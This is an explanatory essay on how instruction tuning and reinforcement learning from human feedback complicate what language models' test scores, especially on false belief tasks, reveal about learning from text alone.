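# How training on human feedback changes what a language model's test results show

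## How language models are trained and how their abilities are tested

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It can produce a sentence, an essay or a working program by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers make these models in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further on instructions, example answers, people's preferences or other rewards, which produces a tuned model. ChatGPT and its competitors run on tuned models, and few people outside research use base models.

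Psychologists and linguists test language models to find out what a model can learn from predicting text alone. If a model trained only to predict text passes a test, then that training was enough to pass it. But most models in use have also learned from sample answers that people wrote and from people's judgments of the models' output. Interpreting their test results therefore requires knowing exactly what those people did and what the test measures.

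### From base model to tuned model

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a passage. Each time, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters in its largest version and was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia.

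A model with this training continues text, which is often different from following the instructions in it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at OpenAI to correct this. In one example, GPT-3 was told in French to write a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, and it responded with three more writing assignments. In another, it was asked what a certain list does in a short piece of code, and it responded with four multiple-choice options without choosing one. These responses are useless as answers but quite sensible as continuations, since a page that opens with a writing assignment may well be a page of writing assignments.

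The models the team made from GPT-3 are called InstructGPT. They are old now, but the published account is unusually detailed, and later chat models used much the same training method.

Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers that the model learns to imitate. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but each passage is now a request followed by a good response. The team used 12,725 training prompts at this stage, of which hired labelers wrote 11,295 and OpenAI's customers submitted 1,430. The labelers' prompts were somewhat less varied than their number suggests, because the team built several training examples from the same instruction by changing the worked examples that came with it.

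Next the team needed a way to judge answers to prompts that had no human-written example answer. They took 33,207 prompts, had the existing models write four to nine answers to each, and asked labelers to rank the answers from best to worst. Four answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The difference between two answers' scores represents how likely a labeler is to prefer one over the other. A difference of zero means even odds, and 1.1 means odds of about three to one. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the reward model learned a rough average of their preferences.

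The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The team ran this loop 256,000 times over 31,144 prompts, all from customers. No person wrote or ranked anything during the loop, because the reward model replaced the labelers. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its SFT version. Reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's scores on several public tests, so the team also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, which made this stage overlap with pretraining.

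The human feedback used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. OpenAI chose them partly for how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers, who also wrote their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues include in their appendix a survey that 19 of the contractors answered. Of those 19, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. A separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the result does not depend on the particular preferences of the original 40, though the second group came from the same two companies.

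Developers have since changed where the training signal comes from and how they use it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without fitting a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human ratings with an automatic check as the source of the reward, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation reaches the right number. Some developers also have another AI system choose the better answer in each pair, often using a written list of principles, and train on its choices as they would on a person's. A model may go through several of these procedures in turn, and its developer does not have to publish the details.

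### Measured ability and underlying capacity

A language model's measured ability is how well it scores on a particular test, with a particular prompt and scoring rule. Its underlying capacity is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not the test shows it.

Schoolteachers know that a correctly marked test can still misrepresent what a student can do. A girl who can do long division may fail an arithmetic test because she barely reads the language it is written in, so her score understates her ability. A boy who cannot divide may get full marks on the same test because he memorized last year's answers and the questions have not changed, in which case his score overstates what he can do.

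Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion). A native English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who gets lost in a sentence with three clauses nested inside each other has run out of working memory but still knows English grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction.

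Psychologists who study infants have to distinguish what infants know from what they can do, because infants do badly on nearly every test one could give an adult. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare measurably longer at a puppet show in which an object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface. On Firestone's reading, the babies had the knowledge, but poor control of their hands hid it. A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language, because apes might have the capacity for language but the wrong vocal tract for speech. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Since his vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, it strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

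Firestone writes about image recognition, and mostly about cases where machines look less capable than they are. With language models, overestimating ability is at least as pressing a problem, because many published tests are on the web and may be in the training text. A model that was trained on a test's questions can score well by recalling the answers, even if it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure.

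The InstructGPT results show that a model's score can change while its capacity stays the same. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When the researchers put a few worked examples in front of GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%. The examples did not change GPT-3's parameters, so part of the original gap must have come from GPT-3 not showing what it could do. Getting a model to show a capacity it already has, by prompting or light training, is called elicitation. How well it works depends on who does it. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good examples, and a longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

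Perhaps tuning as a whole is elicitation on a larger scale. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI suggested that its procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Figures from Ouyang and colleagues support the claim about computing power. Pretraining the largest model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day), against 4.9 for SFT and 60 for the reinforcement learning. Using so little computing power and data limits how much tuning can teach overall, but it is weaker evidence about any one ability. The boy in the example, for instance, memorized his answers in an evening, though years of schooling had not taught him division.

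### A test about a moved book

The false belief task is a test of whether someone can say where a character wrongly thinks an object is. Psychologists have used it with children since Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's study of 1983, and it works in writing as well as with dolls. A short version goes like this:

> Sean leaves his book in the box and goes off to the kitchen. While he is gone, Anna takes the book out and hides it in the basket. Sean comes back. Sean thinks the book is in the ...

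The book is in the basket, but Sean can't know that, so the right word is "box". To choose it, the reader has to distinguish what Sean believes about the room from what is true.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave passages of this kind to people and to versions of GPT-3. They wrote 12 new stories, each in 16 versions, so that none of the 192 passages could have appeared in the models' training data. In half of the passages, the character watches the move, so the right answer is the new place ("basket" in the example). Without these passages, a model could get every item right by always naming the first hiding place. To block similar shortcuts, the researchers also varied which place the story mentioned first and which last, and mentioned both equally often.

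The simplest way to score a model is to read the answer it writes, as one would when testing a person. The model passes the item if the next word is "box" and fails if it writes "basket", "kitchen" or an off-topic remark about Sean.

The alternative is to skip the written answer and look at the probabilities behind it. Suppose that a model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over all other words. The log odds are the log probability of one answer minus the log probability of the other. With natural logarithms:

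log(0.6) − log(0.2) = −0.51 − (−1.61) ≈ 1.1

A positive number means the model gives "box" a higher probability than "basket", a negative number means the reverse, and zero means the two are equally probable. The value of 1.1 means "box" is three times as probable. If a place name spans several tokens, the researcher first adds up the tokens' log probabilities.

The two methods can disagree, as a few more invented numbers show.

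| Story | Probability of "box" | Probability of "basket" | Log odds | Most probable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sean is away during the move | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | "box" (right) |
| Sean watches the move | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | "box" (wrong) |
| Sean is away, different model | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.10 | "kitchen", at 0.50 (wrong) |

The model in the top two rows writes "box" whether or not Sean saw anything, but its log odds fall from 1.10 to 0.25. Sean's presence therefore did make a difference, though one too small to change the written answer. The model in the bottom row has the same log odds as the one in the top row, yet it would write "kitchen", because log odds compare only the two words that the researcher chose and leave out anything else the model might write.

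Trott and colleagues used both methods on text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3. The model gave the right place a higher probability than the wrong one on 74.5% of passages and wrote the right word on 73.4%, so the two methods gave similar results here. People who passed the study's attention checks got 82.7% right.

The researchers also tested davinci, the base model from which they said OpenAI had made the tuned one. It wrote the right word on 60.4% of passages, 13 percentage points below the tuned model. The base model may have been able to follow Sean's beliefs just as well but lost points by writing some third word, much as GPT-3 responded to a request for a story with more requests for stories. Or the further training may have taught the tuned model something about keeping track of people in a text that pretraining had not. The two scores alone fit either explanation, so they don't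 show whether the tuned model's higher score reflects an ability it already had from pretraining.

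## What a test result shows about learning from text alone

Psychologists disagree about how people come to understand other minds. Some think the ability is innate, a product of evolution. Others think children learn it from dealing with people, or from language, which is full of talk about what people know, want and believe. Nobody can raise a child on language alone, but a base model learns only from text, so testing one looks like a way to find out whether language is enough.

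The idea being tested is that people can learn a given ability at least partly from the statistics of language, that is, from which words tend to follow which others. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. The argument connecting it to a model's test score has two premises.

- Premise 1: The model learned only from the statistics of text.
- Premise 2: The model shows the ability.
- Conclusion: The statistics of text are enough to learn the ability.

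Such a result can show that text alone is enough for some learner to acquire an ability, but it doesn't show how people acquire it. A model might learn from text what children learn from their parents. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, a set of six tests of reasoning about mental states, Jones, Trott and Bergen also warn that language models see orders of magnitude more words than a person does in a lifetime. If an ability takes hundreds of billions of words to learn from text alone, children don't learn it that way.

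Premise 2 depends on how well the test measures the ability. Premise 1 was plausible for GPT-3 after pretraining alone, but training on human feedback makes it false. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) gave this reason in *Does reading words help you to read minds?* for avoiding models trained with RLHF, and called RLHF "an additional training signal beyond distributional language statistics". They accepted that RLHF might improve a model's score, but the score would no longer be evidence about learning from text alone.

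### What human feedback adds

A labeler might rank two answers to a question about where Sean will look for his book, which was moved from a box to a basket while he was out of the room. She prefers the answer that he will look in the box because she understands that he didn't see the book being moved. Her ranking is used to train the reward model, whose scores are used to adjust the language model, so her own theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others know, want and believe) influences the training. If the model later passes a false belief task, it has had help from human theory of mind, which an experiment on learning from text alone has to exclude.

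Pretraining involves no such judgment. Its target is whatever word came next, and a confused sentence counts as much as a careful one.

Developers also choose which behaviors to train. A developer who wants a model to answer reading-comprehension questions can add thousands of them to its training data, regardless of how common they are on the web. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, suspected that this explained some of the differences they measured between OpenAI's models. They couldn't check, because OpenAI's documentation did not list the tasks it had used for supervised fine-tuning.

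The distributional hypothesis is interesting because it is about language as people ordinarily produce it, for their own purposes. Premise 1 is still literally true after SFT, because a demonstration is text, which the model learns by predicting the next token. But by that standard, a thousand worked false belief tasks, written to get a model through the test, would also count as "the statistics of text".

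Feedback also corrects the model's own output. During pretraining, the model predicts text that other people wrote, and nobody evaluates what it would have written itself. In RLHF, the model writes an answer, and training makes that answer more or less probable. This can correct mistakes specific to that model, including ones that no person would make and no web page corrects.

### What each pattern of results supports

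Suppose that a researcher has a base model and a tuned version of it, and gives both the same test.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The base model passes | Pretraining was enough for this model to pass | Whether the pretraining text included the test, or example answers written for training; whether people learn the same way |
| The base model fails | Very little by itself | Whether the model lacks the ability or the prompt failed to bring it out |
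| Only the tuned model passes | Pretraining and tuning together were enough | Which of them supplied the ability |
| Both models fail | Neither kind of training produced a pass on this test | Whether a larger model, different text or a better test would change the result |

The table is lopsided because one clean success shows that text alone can be enough, while no number of failures shows that it can't, since a different learner might still succeed.

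A base model's failure on a test is especially hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues gave davinci, the base version of GPT-3, a range of language tasks with prompts that ended in the word "Answer". When they deleted that word, the share of responses they could read as an answer fell sharply on most of the datasets. The deletion is unlikely to have made davinci understand the passages less well.

Researchers often have only a tuned model's passing result and would like to treat it as if a base model had produced it. They can defend this in several ways.

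### How much information feedback carries

One defense is that feedback is too small to teach a model much. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Nine answers can go in 9! different orders, if the labeler allows no ties, so one ranking carries at most:

log₂(9!) = log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits

Multiplying by the number of prompts gives a ceiling for the whole set:

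33,207 × 18.5 ≈ 614,000 bits ≈ 77 kilobytes

The labelers' rankings contain at most about as much information as a small photograph file. The real figure is lower, since a ranking of four answers carries at most 4.6 bits and the labelers often disagreed. This limit excludes the demonstrations, which people wrote in full. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens, nearly half a million for every bit in the rankings.

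Nobody could teach a model English or any large body of facts with 77 kilobytes of feedback, but many tests require much less. "Answer with the place where the character last saw the object" is 61 characters long, and a model that reliably followed this rule would do well on false belief tasks. More than 1,200 rules of that length would fit in 77 kilobytes. Rankings don't state rules explicitly, so the comparison shows only that the amount of feedback is large enough to convey such rules.

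Selecting a behavior that the model already has takes even fewer bits. If pretraining left a model with a thousand equally likely ways to continue a story about Sean, picking one takes about 10 bits. Feedback may often just select an ability that the model learned from text, as a defender of the argument could say. But the bit count can't establish this, because a short rule fits under the ceiling whether or not the model already had it.

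The amounts of training data have also changed since InstructGPT. *OLMoTrace* (2025) gives the size of the full training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. Pretraining used 4,575 billion tokens and the tuning stages used 1.6 billion, so tuning still accounts for less than 0.04% of the total. But the tuning data is large compared with the language a person encounters. Jones and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 was trained on more than a thousand times as much language as a person encounters, which puts the person's total at less than 300 million tokens. The tuning data for OLMo 2 is over five times that. Anyone who thinks people learn to keep track of beliefs from the language they encounter therefore has little reason to say that this is too little data to teach a model to do the same.

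### Feedback that was already on the web

People online mark answers right or wrong, argue about what a film character knew, and post copies of psychology tests with the solutions. Such text is hard to separate from instruction data. *UltraBERT* (2026), which describes a model that fills in missing words, classes text from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as instruction data. If pretraining text already contained judgments and worked answers, perhaps adding a few more in tuning makes no difference in kind.

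This is partly right. Premise 1 doesn't require text to be free of human judgment, and a base model that passes a test may well have learned from forum arguments about who knew what. But those arguments are part of ordinary language, which people overhear too. Tuning data can contain similar sentences, but it differs from those arguments because it is selected to make the model useful and is about the model's own answers.

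Psychology tests in the training text are a bigger worry, because they cast as much doubt on a base model's pass as on a tuned one's. Jones and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorized their stories. They gave it the first half of each story, sometimes with a note on where the story came from, and compared its continuation with the real second half. The note made no significant difference, and no continuation came close to an exact match. This is decent evidence that the model had not memorized the stories. It could still have been trained on a textbook chapter about how such tests work, and a search for copied passages would not detect that.

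### Children are corrected too

Parents answer children's questions and correct or laugh at their mistakes. A model trained on human feedback may therefore resemble a child more than a model trained only on text does. On this view, researchers who insist on base models are testing a learner unlike any person.

Jones and colleagues compare accounts of mindreading, including ones based on an evolved endowment, social experience and exposure to language. A model tuned on human feedback has had both exposure to language and something a bit like social experience, so its success can't favor one of these two explanations over the other. Similarly, if a child who talks with people all day passes a false belief task, the result doesn't show that exposure to language alone would have been enough.

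The feedback also differs from the feedback a child gets. A parent responds to what the child wants and means, in a setting they share, while the InstructGPT labelers used OpenAI's criteria to rank finished answers to strangers' requests.

A researcher who wants to study social feedback could give it to a model in known amounts. *CLASS-IT* (2025) has some of what such a study would need. It describes two small models, each pretrained on about 728 million words (eight passes through the same text) and then tuned on material that included telephone conversations and instructional items. With models like these, a researcher knows what the tuning contained and can test the model before and after it. But the tuning consists of imitating recorded answers. Nobody responds to what the model writes, and getting responses was the part of a child's experience that made the comparison attractive.

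### The case of text-davinci-002

The argument applies properly only to a model that nobody has tuned, and such models have been surprisingly hard to find. Jones, Trott and Bergen wanted a capable model without RLHF for both of their studies, and chose text-davinci-002 for the main analyses. They disclosed that OpenAI had tuned it on instruction data whose exact contents they did not know.

OpenAI later described the model's training in its index of models for researchers, as Ye and colleagues report. The method, called FeedME (short for "Feedback Made Easy"), fine-tuned the model on demonstrations written by people and on model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same description from the same index.

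FeedME has no reward model and no PPO, so text-davinci-002 really was a model without RLHF. But labelers judged the answers, OpenAI decided what to train on, and some of the training text was model output that had survived a human filter. The difference from reinforcement learning is smaller than the names suggest. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers and the training program adjusts its parameters in the direction

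Σ rᵢ ∇ log p(answerᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward for an answer, p is the probability the model gives it, and ∇ (the gradient) is the direction of change that raises that probability fastest. Set the reward to 1 for answers rated 7 out of 7 and to 0 for the rest. The low-rated answers drop out of the sum, and what remains is supervised fine-tuning on the top-rated ones. The match is exact only if the model being trained wrote the answers. OpenAI's entry doesn't identify the models that did. If any of them had been through RLHF, then text-davinci-002 learned from RLHF at second hand.

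According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a later base model trained on natural language and billions of lines of source code. Researchers had assumed it was a tuned version of davinci. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 therefore mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of different pretraining, and this also applies to the false belief scores of Trott and colleagues.

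### Recursive mindreading

Recursive mindreading means keeping track of beliefs about beliefs. For example, if Elaine knows that Bernard feels that she doesn't know him well enough to date, the reader has to track what Elaine knows about Bernard's feelings. Jones and colleagues used four stories, adapted from a 2015 study of people, whose plots nest mental states up to seven levels deep. At each level, the reader chooses between two continuations, only one of which fits the story. Matching control questions nest facts unrelated to mental states, such as who is whose sister.

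The researchers scored a model by the probabilities it gave the two continuations. They corrected for how probable each one was without the story, since a short or familiar sentence can be probable whatever comes before it. On the questions about mental states, guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Who answered | Correct on mental-state questions |
|---|---|
| ada (base, 2.7 billion parameters) | 63% |
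| davinci (base, 175 billion parameters) | 65% |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned, 175 billion parameters) | 73% |
| People | 85% |

On questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, text-davinci-002 scored 86% and people scored 87%. From the fifth level on, the model's accuracy was not significantly above chance. It still scored above 80% on the control questions at all seven levels, so long chains did not cause the drop. Jones and colleagues concluded that text statistics can support some tracking of nested beliefs, and that people probably use something more.

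The relevant score for the sufficiency argument, however, is davinci's 65%. It is some evidence that text can teach a little of this, though much less than 73% would suggest. Davinci is 65 times the size of ada but scored only two points higher, while the tuned model, which is the same size as davinci, scored another eight points higher. Jones and colleagues took this as a sign that the quality of the data may matter more than the scale of the model. The human feedback or the source code used to train the tuned model would also explain its gain.

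The gap might also be partly luck. Each model answered 112 mental-state questions (four stories, seven levels and four combinations of format), so eight points is about nine questions. If the questions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about six points. It is probably larger, because the questions all draw on the same four stories.

The tuned model, text-davinci-002, does not always score higher than davinci. One of the six tests in Jones and colleagues' other study depends on the word "some", which people usually take to mean "not all" if the speaker has looked at everything. In one version of the test, davinci scored 50% and text-davinci-002 only 25%, although the researchers suspected that the wording was ambiguous. Someone who had tested only text-davinci-002 might have attributed the failure to learning from text alone.

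The fairest comparison would have used code-davinci-002, the actual base of text-davinci-002. Ye and colleagues made that comparison on ordinary language tasks. The tuned model was better at judging whether two sentences mean the same and at working out what a pronoun refers to, and about the same or worse on the other tasks. When sorting opinions in laptop reviews, for example, code-davinci-002 got 97% right after three worked examples, against about 85% for text-davinci-002. They tested the base model on only 100 items per dataset, and none of these tasks is much like recursive mindreading. Still, it would be rash to assume that FeedME made the model better at everything, or that feedback explains its whole advantage over davinci.

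### Instruction data inside base models

A researcher who downloads a model with "base" in its name may still get one that has been trained on instructions with answers. Many developers now end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, in which they train the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text that often includes such examples. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, counts mid-training as part of pretraining, so a model that has been through it is still a base model by that definition.

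Ai2 publishes its training data, so readers can check how much instruction-style data its base models are trained on. OLMo 2's mid-training collection contains 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a large set of language tasks rewritten as instructions, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 100-billion-token mid-training mix for the next generation, with 5 billion tokens from FLAN and 1.1 billion from Tulu 3 SFT, a set of example answers that Ai2 had assembled for tuning chat models. About 2.1 billion more are step-by-step reasoning from QwQ and Gemini, tuned models made by Alibaba and Google. Olmo 3 Base is trained on all of this before tuning.

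SFT works almost the same way as pretraining. It usually wraps each example in a chat format and trains the model only on the answer's tokens, whereas pretraining normally uses every token. Whether a worked answer counts as "pretraining" or "tuning" depends largely on when the developer used it. So if Olmo 3 Base passes a test, premise 1 is in doubt in much the same way as it was for text-davinci-002.

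A small amount of instruction data may be enough to affect a model's test results. The training mixture for *UltraBERT* was 2.5% instruction data, and the resulting model could answer multiple-choice questions with no tuning and no worked examples, an ability the paper credits to that data. Some of what looks like a base model's ability may therefore be practice with the format of tests. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives some small models a phase of FLAN instructions and a control model the same number of tokens of plain web text. Researchers could run a theory-of-mind test on both to separate ability from practice with the format.

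Training text collected from the web since late 2022 can include answers from ChatGPT and its competitors that people have posted, and some developers add model-written text on purpose. A model trained on these answers learns partly from the labelers who shaped the chatbots, even if the model itself was never trained on human feedback.

### Which base models remain

Most "base" releases contain some instruction data, according to *Trinity Large*, a report from Arcee AI, which trains open models. The claim is partly a sales pitch, since the company was releasing an alternative, but Ai2's published data mixes provide limited support for it. Arcee AI released versions of its 400-billion-parameter model from several points in training. Trinity-Large-Base was trained on all 17 trillion tokens, while Trinity-Large-TrueBase is the same model after 10 trillion, before the company added any instruction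 data.

Even TrueBase is not a model of ordinary human writing. The team generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full dataset, largely by having models rephrase existing material. The run used only 7 trillion tokens after the TrueBase checkpoint, so if it used all the synthetic text, at least a trillion tokens of it came before. Models that can rephrase a page on request are normally tuned, so human feedback may have influenced TrueBase through this text.

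Other developers still release base weights. Ai2 does so for its OLMo models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the release of the complete training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints as well. Researchers can test OLMo 2 from before mid-training, and can use the OLMoTrace tool to look for training documents that match a tuned model's answer word for word. Researchers also use Alibaba's base models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, starts from Qwen3-14B Base. But open weights without the training data don't let anyone check what a base model was trained on.

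OpenAI replaced its original davinci base model with another, davinci-002, which it describes as not trained to follow instructions. The training text for davinci-002 ends in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company is retiring, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and recommends tuned models as replacements.

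Researchers can still train their own models on older web text. The experiments in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* began with C4, a collection published before chatbots were common, which removes most concerns about what the model has read. However, the largest model had only 1 billion parameters, less than half as many as ada. A model that small is likely to fail a hard test of theory of mind, and a base model's failure is the least informative result about what text can teach.

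## Whether reward training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

If tuning only brought out abilities that a model already had, the shortage of clean base models would matter much less, because a researcher who saw a tuned model pass a test could conclude that pretraining had supplied the ability. In 2022, OpenAI took roughly the view that tuning had only brought out existing abilities in InstructGPT. Researchers have argued about this view since, mostly over mathematics problems, and much of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to already have an ability.

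### What reward training aims for

RLHF has two aims: a high reward, and a model that stays close to the one it started from. Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, q(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The best q is the one that gives the largest value of

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, which is zero if training changed nothing and grows as training shifts probability to answers that were unlikely under p. The number β sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward.

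A little algebra gives the optimum. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products p(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting q\* into the combined sum turns the objective into

β log Z − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / q\*(y)]

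Training can't change β log Z. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of q from q\*, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals q\*. So the optimum is q\*, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

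Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a question 5% of the time. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) is about 148, and the right answer's new probability is

(0.05 × 148) / (0.05 × 148 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.89

The same calculation for other starting points shows how much depends on β.

| Starting probability of the right answer | At the optimum, β = 0.2 | At the optimum, β = 0.1 |
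|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

In this calculation, a high reward can make a rare answer the usual one, but no reward can raise an answer's probability from zero. The starting model may already be fine-tuned. InstructGPT's was the SFT version, so p already reflected anything the model had learned from the labelers' demonstrations before reward training began.

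### Why real training can miss the optimum

The formula describes an ideal result for one prompt at a time. Actual training adjusts the model using answers that the model happens to write, so it can't reinforce a right answer that the model never writes.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in most of the recent experiments. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In groups of eight, an answer with a 5% chance appears in about a third of groups, while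 one with a 0.1% chance appears in fewer than one in a hundred. Training could therefore take a very long time to produce the 13% in the table.

Training can also improve a model more than the formula predicts. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on easy problems changes its answers to hard ones. A solution that had almost no chance of appearing before training may become likely even if the model never produced it during training. For the same reason, training on some problems can make the model's answers to others worse.

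### When "it was already there" means very little

A language model computes its probabilities with a function that never outputs exactly zero, so every base model, even one with random parameters, gives every possible answer some probability. If "the ability was already there" means only that the right answer had a probability above zero, the claim is true of every base model and is no evidence that pretraining produced the ability.

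Consider a problem that takes 20 steps, all of which have to be right. A model that gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, solves the problem with probability

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about once in a million tries. If training raises its accuracy to 95% a step, the figure becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Did the training add an ability? The model could already do every step, after a fashion. But nobody would hire an accountant who balanced the books once in a million attempts on the grounds that the skill was in there somewhere.

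Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, make the same argument with a five-step problem, where raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate on the whole problem from 0.2% to 17%. They count this as a new capability. The arithmetic assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is only approximately true of a model that can notice a mistake and go back.

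One way to make the claim more precise is to set a budget for sampling, search and training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviors it can produce in practice within a limited budget. Tuning that makes those behaviors more reliable is elicitation, and tuning that changes which behaviors the model can produce in practice is creation. They accept that the answer depends on the budget, since the 20-step solution is out of reach with a thousand samples but within reach with ten million. They also point out that the type of training does not determine which occurs. SFT can create a capability if the example answers contain something the model could not have produced, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit an existing one.

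A budget doesn't help with a test that has only two answers. Suppose that a base model gives "box" and "basket" a probability of 50% each, whether or not Sean saw his book being moved. It isn't tracking Sean's beliefs, though it often produces both words. Now suppose that the reward favors "box" by 1 when Sean was away and "basket" by 1 when he was watching, with β at 0.2. At the optimum, the right word has a probability of 99% in both stories. Training has only reweighted two words that the model already produced, but this reweighting created the entire connection between the word and what Sean saw. A false belief task therefore requires checking whether the base model's probabilities already shifted with the story, since the availability of the right word isn't evidence either way.

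### Early comparisons of chat models

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam collection before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the tuning had not substantially altered the model's capability. Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base GPT-4 | After RLHF |
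|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT, math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of this is probably luck. The GRE scores are consistent with 23 and 27 right answers out of 40, a gap that could easily be chance. But the average change would also be about zero if RLHF had helped with some subjects and hurt others, so the average is weak evidence that nothing changed.

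The choice of exams also makes the conclusion more likely. The exams depend heavily on school and college knowledge, which rankings carry too little information to teach. A harder test of the conclusion would use a skill that fits into one short rule. OpenAI also left free-response questions out of the comparison, because its method of collecting written answers probably gave an advantage to a model that follows instructions.

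A few months later, *LIMA* (2023) proposed a stronger version of this view, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. *LIMA* used SFT on 1,000 human-written prompts and answers, with no ratings or reward. Some examples came from question-and-answer forums and some were written by the team, who chose varied prompts and a uniform style of answer.

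*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a pretrained model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples from the task being tested, either grade-school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific examples produced much better scores, so training a model in a helpful chat style doesn't bring out everything that 1,000 examples can. It is less clear whether the mathematics examples taught mathematics. They may instead have got the model to write out its working, which it could perhaps have done all along.

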